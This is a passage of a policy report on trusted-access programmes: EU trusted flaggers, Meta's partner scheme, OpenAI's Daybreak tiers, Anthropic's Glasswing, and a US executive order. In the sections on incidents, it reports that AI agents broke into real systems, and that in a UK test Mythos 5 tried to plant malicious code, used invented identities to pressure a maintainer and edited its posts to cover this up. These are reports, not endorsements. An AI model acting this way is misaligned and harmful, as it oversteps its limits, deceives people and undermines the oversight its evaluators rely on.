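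The European Commission's own draft guidelines advise against giving trusted flagger status to authorities that can issue removal orders, because platforms might not be able to tell a request from a command. Twenty-eight rights groups, including EFF, asked the Commission to withdraw its plan to give Frontex this status (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). They predict that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders".

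The Commission can reply that Frontex would only request orders, which national authorities could refuse to issue. That would comply with the wording of the draft, but a platform that rejected a notice from Frontex would know that an order might follow. GNI points out that formal orders come with judicial oversight and a public record of each request, while a flagger publishes its figures once a year. A government body with trusted flagger status could therefore get similar results with much less scrutiny.

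None of the 90 flaggers approved by November was an EU agency or a police force. If the Frontex plan is adopted, a status created for outside experts will extend to an agency with its own enforcement interests. Legislators would have to approve the change openly, so it would not be drift in the strict sense.

### Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Meta runs a voluntary counterpart, the Trusted Partner programme, through which more than 400 civil society groups around the world can alert the company to dangerous posts and threatened accounts. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes it as open to reports in any policy area. The programme covers content that breaks Meta's own rules, whether or not it is illegal. Meta chooses the partners and decides how quickly to answer them.

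In 2023 Internews, a media development charity that was itself a partner, reviewed Meta's programme in *Safety at Stake*, drawing on the experience of about two dozen partners. Some had waited months for a reply, even when reporting an imminent danger. Partners in Ukraine could generally expect a reply within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region could go unanswered for months. Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture. That objection is fair for average response times, but Meta had the figures for every partner and could have published them.

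A case from Haiti later that year supports Internews's account. A partner warned Meta about a video of a crowd breaking into a police station to reach a suspected gang member, and Meta took more than two weeks to remove it. By then most of the danger had passed, and a majority of the Oversight Board wanted the video restored for its news value. The Board also told Meta to assess how promptly it was answering its partners.

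European flaggers also complain of slow answers, but they can complain to a regulator about a platform, and the platform cannot revoke their status. Van de Kerkhof considers these legal obligations especially valuable now that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are cutting back on moderation. But only organisations based in the EU can apply for the status, so a group in Ethiopia or Haiti still depends on Meta's goodwill. EFF and ARTICLE 19 therefore asked the Commission to ensure that the legal scheme supplements the voluntary ones without marginalising such groups.

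## OpenAI's verified access for security work

A security researcher who wants fewer refusals from OpenAI's models applies to OpenAI, which also sells the models, whereas an organisation that wants trusted flagger status applies to a public regulator. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 because the safeguards that keep its models from helping attackers also hindered defenders. The programme has since become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

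### From a pilot to Daybreak

At first, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security tasks, but researchers and teams that needed a more permissive model could only express interest in being invited. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Verified users could ask for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code.

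OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and wanted to automate access decisions over time. Researchers unknown to the company can at least apply, which answers one complaint about invitation-only access such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

OpenAI has been more selective with its strongest security models. When it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, only about 30 partners got the new version at first, according to CyberMaterial. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, also went to a small group of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux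 kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September the programme had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* added that NATO's core institutions also had access. OpenAI has not published how many people or organisations applied.

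In June, an OpenAI help page described Trusted Access as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak", meaning that it set the conditions for using Daybreak products. Applicants now see little difference between the two names, and the company form is now called *Request Daybreak Access*. OpenAI also rates its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, so the argument for verified access extends to biologists, but OpenAI has published little detail on how they would get that access.

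### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI runs software outside the model that screens security requests and can block them. If a request gets through, the model's training may still lead it to refuse. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the external screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added specialised models trained to refuse less.

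*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the outer screen and 2.0% without it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference here. OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine tasks, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, but has published no comparable figure for those.

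One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the outer screen, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method. Such a program is useful to both security testers and thieves, so whether a 95% completion rate is desirable depends on how well OpenAI has chosen the users.

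The tiers have since become more complicated, as OpenAI's current help page shows:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
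| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, which does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general models. An independent researcher who has passed every check therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as a member of the public, while an employee of a company with Red access can get fewer refusals.

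In August, OpenAI described Blue and Red together as available to "approved individuals" and organisations. Its help page now says that some individuals may have Red "as an exception" but that individuals can't apply for it. The page doesn't explain how anyone gets an exception. The gap in access between individuals and organisations may narrow, since Shao reported in November that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers through Blue.

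Within an approved company, the exemption is fairly narrow. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. Someone who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request.

### Who gets in

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and pass an identity check run by Persona, a verification company. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. As the earlier filter example showed, even a few unverified people using verified accounts can remove the justification for an exemption.

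OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how companies seek access. An administrator applies for Blue through the product, Persona may verify the business, and OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks". To ask about Red, the administrator contacts the company's account representative at OpenAI. Customers approved for GPT-6 Cyber normally also have to allow API access to the model only from approved internet addresses.

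OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not publish how much each factor counts. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria, because an identity check cannot show whether an applicant has this ability. It also favours large security vendors, which again makes it hard to tell a list based on merit from one based on revenue.

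There is no public evidence that a customer's size or spending speeds up approval. OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement "alone does not guarantee access", which leaves open whether it helps. Account representatives usually have an interest in keeping customers happy, so it matters whether they only pass on requests for Red or also influence the decisions. Shao describes the security models as part of a push for more business customers, for which OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing approval rates and waiting times by customer size.

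O'Shei (2026), a software developer, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts. The volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on have no such budgets and may face attackers with similar tools. The criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, although Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, is among the model's early users.

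It is less fair for Daybreak as a whole. By April OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, a hundred times the $10 million in credits it had offered in February. Those eligible include open-source maintainers, water utilities, community banks and local governments. The subsidies help with cost, but applicants still need approval, and OpenAI warns on the form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

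Applicants in poorer countries may find it harder to benefit. OpenAI started the subsidies in the United States and planned to extend them to "partner countries", without naming any. It has not published approvals by country, so outsiders can't tell how many researchers in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh have access. Identity checks can also cause problems. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes being locked out of a different verification process, also run by Persona, after submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese. This is a single complaint, but software that handles some countries' documents badly would exclude people even if nobody intended it to.

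### The participant terms

Companies that join accept an addendum to their ordinary contract with OpenAI. It allows only the customer's own staff to use the service, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". It bans unauthorised access, credential theft, data theft and denial-of-service attacks, among other things. Customers may analyse malware, teach, respond to incidents and plan simulated attacks, provided they do not enable real harm or target live systems without permission.

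The exemption therefore lifts refusals, but customers must still follow the usage policy. A bank may ask for an exploit that works against its own server, but it may not use the exploit on a competitor's. OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything done with their approved accounts.

The person who signs attests that:

- the application is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, after careful checking;
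- they have the authority to sign and have obtained any internal approval;
- they will tell OpenAI promptly if any of the information stops being true.

Failure to report a change is a material breach of contract. The customer must also report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. These duties help keep the list up to date, but they rely on the customer to report itself, and the customer has the most to lose from doing so. Facebook's annual certification for app developers had the same weakness.

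If misuse of a customer's approved accounts harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. Unlimited liability gives a company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a large bank can accept it much more easily than a three-person consultancy that a single lawsuit could bankrupt.

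The addendum has no clause on monitoring or data retention. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls elsewhere, and since the launch it has used automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Daybreak approval does not include this, and in April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models where it could not see how customers used them. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API with Zero Data Retention now generally need a further arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Security firms have good reasons not to want a supplier to store details of unfixed flaws, but misuse is harder to investigate without records.

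OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" whenever it considers this necessary for the safety, security or integrity of its services "or its business". It does not have to give notice, reasons or a refund, and the addendum includes no right of appeal. A trusted flagger in Europe, by comparison, gets a chance to respond before a regulator revokes its status.

Facebook's contract with whitelisted developers gave it the same "sole discretion", but the 2019 settlement barred it from letting a developer's advertising budget affect penalties. OpenAI's terms have no such restriction, so the company could suspend a small customer for conduct it overlooks in a large one. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

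The addendum also sets no expiry date for Blue or Red status, so a company can keep either without a scheduled review. Access to the most dangerous models is less likely to continue unreviewed, because a company with Red access needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

### Partners and their clients

Ordinary Daybreak customers may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. In August OpenAI made a large exception for its partners. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are among the companies that can use the models in their products and in work for clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By September partners were offering more than 35 such products and services.

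According to Pipeline, OpenAI's arrangement has a better safeguard than Meta's had with its advertising agencies, because the partner keeps control of the model rather than giving the client access. A consultant who runs the model for a client can check that the client owns the system and refuse a suspicious job.

A product built on the model may offer less protection, depending on what it lets the client do. A scanner that only suggests repairs to the client's own code is fairly safe, while a tool that writes exploits on demand would be close to reselling access to the model. Pipeline reports that partners' safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing limits, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, but that wording does not commit every partner to all of them.

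The partner programme may also affect competition. OpenAI allows ordinary customers to test other people's systems with explicit permission, but tells them not to use Daybreak for "externally offered security services". A small firm that tests clients' systems for a living could reasonably conclude that it must become a partner to use the models for its main business. If OpenAI approves large firms first, they gain an advantage over smaller rivals, even if it chose them purely for their skill.

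### Blocked work and lost access

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate security work, and Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models generally. Verified users had the problem too. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user, said in OpenAI's announcement that the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. OpenAI selected this testimonial, but it is consistent with the test results.

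Customers asked OpenAI for looser treatment and got it, which is part of what a finding of capture requires. Such a finding also requires that the looser safeguards stopped serving their purpose, and nothing shows that they did. OpenAI set up the programme to reduce wrongful refusals for defenders, and defenders' complaints are a reasonable guide to where those refusals occur. The conclusion would be different if misuse had risen and OpenAI had kept the safeguards loose to please its customers.

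Approved users can still have requests refused. OpenAI advises them to check their settings and, if a clearly defensive request is refused, to send the details to its support staff. It has not published how often staff agree that a refusal was wrong.

Some individuals have had trouble getting or keeping access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing Daybreak Blue without explanation a day after receiving it, and another reports the same problem. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check but OpenAI rejected the application. Support staff reportedly said they could not find out why or escalate the case. Anthropic had immediately accepted the same person into its verification programme.

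A third user had been in the programme since April, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. This user's work email address did not qualify for the new account security, so OpenAI support suggested switching to a personal one. The user opened a new account and passed Persona's check but was rejected.

Forum posts cannot show how common such problems are, since people whose applications go smoothly rarely write about it. But OpenAI has confirmed on a help page that it wrongly disrupted some users' access: "This was our error, and we’re sorry for the disruption." It invited users who had received an email about the problem to verify again, but said it would judge them under its current requirements and might not restore their access. A right of appeal would have let these users ask OpenAI to correct its mistake without having to qualify again.

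### Misuse and missing figures

OpenAI has not published what share of applicants it rejects, what share of members it removes or how often verified users misuse their access. The completion rates in its August announcement measure how often a model answers test requests. They don't show whether the people using the model are entitled to its help, and a model that helped every attacker who gained verified access would still score very well.

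There appears to be no public case of a verified user misusing the programme. The screening may be working, or OpenAI may have missed misuse or dealt with it privately. Cross-check looked orderly from outside for eight years, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the screening works, especially for a programme less than a year old.

The most serious known incident connected with OpenAI's security work involved the company's own AI agents, not a dishonest customer. Earlier in 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees said in August that the agents had used a message board they had created to share information about flaws. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

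The incident matters for Daybreak because OpenAI can verify who is using a model without knowing what the model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues something its user did not intend. It encourages customers to run agents in isolated environments and to use a review system that can block destructive actions. *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training OpenAI's newest security model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

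## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

OpenAI let anyone apply for verified access and became more selective as its models grew stronger, whereas Anthropic began with a short list of organisations it had chosen. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It also launched Project Glasswing that day, which let the chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Most other security professionals could not apply to use a Mythos model until October.

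### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

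Anthropic said it had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from using such a model, and it believed no other company had them either. In June it estimated that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted its partners to use that time to repair the software that most people depend on, which is the differential access argument in practice.

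### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), three networking and security companies (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits, about $2 million each if split equally, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

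Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. At those prices, reading ten million tokens of code once and writing a million tokens of analysis would cost $375. A thorough search takes many passes, but for a large software company the price matters much less than permission to use the model.

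On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic did not name these either, but some members disclosed their own membership. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that BT was the first British firm to join publicly. A few Indian organisations also gained access, but Free Press Journal could not identify them in *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

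Anthropic published its main criterion, that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it arrived at its estimates, why it admitted members below that figure, who made the final decisions or what would cause a member to lose access. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

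### Need or relationship

Anthropic had financial ties to several of the companies it chose. Techdirt describes Amazon as one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing power and sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Anthropic therefore had commercial reasons to please these companies, and some of them stood to earn money as the programme grew.

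The same companies would be near the top of almost any list based on need. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most of the world's phones and personal computers, and the Linux Foundation supports the software that runs most servers. Excluding them to avoid a conflict of interest would have left billions of people less safe.

The less obvious choices would be better evidence of whether Anthropic favours its customers. Suppose 100 organisations maintain software whose failure would affect more than 100 million people, and half of them were already Anthropic customers. If Anthropic admitted 40 of the 50 customers but only 15 of the 50 others, need could not explain the gap. Better security might explain it, since existing customers may find Anthropic's requirements easier to meet. An outsider would therefore also have to compare customers with non-customers that met the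 same requirements, and Anthropic has not published the figures to do this.

It would also help to know whether sales staff helped make the decisions, when each member first asked for access, and whether members bought more from Anthropic afterwards. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview before the June expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This is evidence of pressure, which the cross-check case lacked. But Anthropic had planned from the start to let more organisations in, and nobody has shown that it admitted an applicant because of lobbying or that the newcomers had little need for the model. The evidence therefore falls well short of meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

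Financial ties do not guarantee that a partner will side with Anthropic, either. Techdirt reports that Amazon alerted the US government to the weakness that led to a federal block on Anthropic's newest models in June.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to house this kind of work. By August it was instead choosing additional Glasswing members in collaboration with the US government. The government's involvement checks Anthropic's commercial interests, but outsiders gain little from it unless Anthropic or the government publishes the reasons for its choices.

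### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

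Outsiders cannot check the total, because companies seldom publish details of flaws in their own code before fixing them. Anthropic had promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and, where possible, on the flaws that had been fixed. The May update, published halfway through that period, gave examples of partners' fixes but no total.

The public record covers different flaws, the ones Anthropic itself found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard that counts them at each stage and a ledger that lists each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The last row below comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

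| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

VulnCheck calls the 217 fixes "a staggering failure", but the figure doesn't cover the 10,000 flaws in the partners' software, most of which would never appear in this ledger. It also seems to understate the fixes to open-source software. VulnCheck found only 15 more entries marked as fixed in November than in September, while Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 quoted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) to 629. Anthropic waits for a disclosure period to end before it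 reveals which project a flaw was in, so the ledger probably lags behind the patches. In its own search, VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerability records that it could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of entries marked as fixed.

Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 6% (97 of 1,596), according to dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced.

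The quality of the reports is a stronger ground for criticism. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real flaws, but it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by early November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had looked at 34 of the 45 reports he received. Of those 34, nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

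Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would produce the same result. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicate entries, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, that many of the company's reports duplicated its own other findings.

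Maintainers were slow to patch mainly because they had too little time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can patch faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Many organisations may therefore benefit less from access to Mythos than from a few more engineers.

### The defenders left out

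All 11 launch partners are American, and most are among the world's richest companies. Glasswing had only about 200 members even after the June expansion, although Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Security companies without access had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had it from the first day. Axios called AI companies a new "power center" in cybersecurity for this reason.

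Anthropic replies that it started where a repair would protect the most people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update benefits without using Mythos. A flaw in software that 100 million people use matters far more than one in a system that serves 100,000. If Anthropic could support only 50 organisations in April, it was reasonable to choose those whose code others depend on.

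That reply does not cover software that only one organisation uses. Microsoft will not search a Nairobi bank's in-house payment system for flaws, but an attacker with a similar model might. Organisations that are slow to install updates also benefit less from other people's fixes. Giving some organisations access first is fair to the others only if the others get access before attackers have comparable tools, so the justification weakens with time.

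Anthropic searched more than 1,000 small open-source projects for vulnerabilities, so maintainers could benefit without access to the model, but they also had to deal with the reports. They could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund pays in Claude credits and began with a few large grants. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the time it takes to check them.

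Anthropic also offers some of the model's benefits without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to search their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive descriptions of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. This widens access at much less risk than giving more organizations the model itself, though only paying business customers can use it.

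### How security professionals apply

The Cyber Verification Program is now the main way for security professionals to get looser safeguards on Claude. Anthropic started it in the spring for its less powerful models and added Mythos in October. The program has three tiers and, unlike Glasswing, detailed published requirements.

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access, the middle tier, needs one recognised proof of competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply evidence of recent work. A newcomer can therefore qualify by getting public credit for finding a flaw. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, but a rejected firm can check whether it met them.

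Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access, the top tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This helps someone who left out a document, but it is not an appeal to a different reviewer.

Anthropic's rules on clients are stricter than Meta's rules for advertising agencies. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers with Claude, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before a client sees them. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. These rules should prevent a trusted firm from extending its access to people Anthropic has not vetted, if Anthropic can detect firms that break them.

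Commercial relationships still matter in parts of the application process. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their sales representative. Companies now apply through a common portal, but some still have to ask their account team for an exemption from data retention, similar to the one some OpenAI customers have. Anthropic does not publish its criteria for granting the retention exemption.

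Glasswing members also had an advantage over new applicants because they moved into Specialized Access without fresh approval. New applicants must show what work they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, even though it chose many Glasswing members because their software or infrastructure was critical. The transfer works like a grandfather clause, so some members probably have looser safeguards than they would get if they applied today.

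### Access from outside the list

People outside the list gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that they were a handful of users in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group gain access. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

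Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. There is no public evidence that the group harmed anyone. Its members seem to have been curious rather than malicious, but the controls did not screen for intent.

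*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, described Glasswing as managing the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments. The leak came through one of those environments, so vetting the member organisations could not have prevented it. The leak also made the exclusion of others look worse, because the Discord group had got the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency (Tech Brew, 2026).

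### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The most serious known incident involving Mythos happened while a trusted evaluator was testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, may switch off developers' cyber safeguards to measure what a model can do. In July 2026 it asked seven models to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. It ran the test 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5, and deliberately left the models connected to the internet.

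In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

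AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch what the models did during the tests. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it had not reconsidered soon enough. This resembles drift, since the permission stayed the same while giving models internet access became much more dangerous.

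The test's design was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a faulty instruction led the model to infer it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The model also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, defended the experiment in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* as "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that AISI should have been watching from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring."

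The model's behaviour is harder to explain as confusion about what was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

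AISI handled the aftermath well. It published its report a week after discovering the incident, contacted the people affected and planned an outside review. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring. Meta's cross-check, by contrast, ran for eight years before a leak forced the company to explain it.

Another outside evaluator had made a different mistake, a configuration error that connected Claude models to the internet during its tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which they gained unauthorised access to real systems during these tests. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of these cases, which happened in January and was not discovered until August.

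AISI stressed that the public could not use Mythos 5 in the form it had tested. Glasswing members had something closer to that form, since they received Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the public counterpart, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but it warned that agents could also cause harm in "privileged-access" settings, where nobody intends to misuse them. Anthropic's published criteria for Glasswing covered how much damage an attack on a member could do, but not how closely a member had to monitor the model.

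## The US government's list of trusted partners

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves which organisations could use their strongest models before the public. By the end of that month, the US government was choosing too. Organisations that officials clear as "trusted partners" can now get advanced models early, under a framework that the White House has shown to some AI companies but not to the public. The press has reported that there are about 100 partners. The government has published neither their names nor its criteria for selecting them.

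### What the executive order provides

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which carries the full text, it concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with these steps:

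1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
2. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government select those partners together.
4. The partners get the model early, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

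All of this is formally voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the order as encouraging developers to take part but not requiring them to. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the defenders the scheme is meant to help have to wait too. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

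The licensing clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Another clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, so officials could still restrict a model under some other law. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an organisation left off the list cannot use the order to challenge the decision in court. It does not require officials to publish criteria, give reasons or review a partner's status after a certain time.

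### The June restrictions

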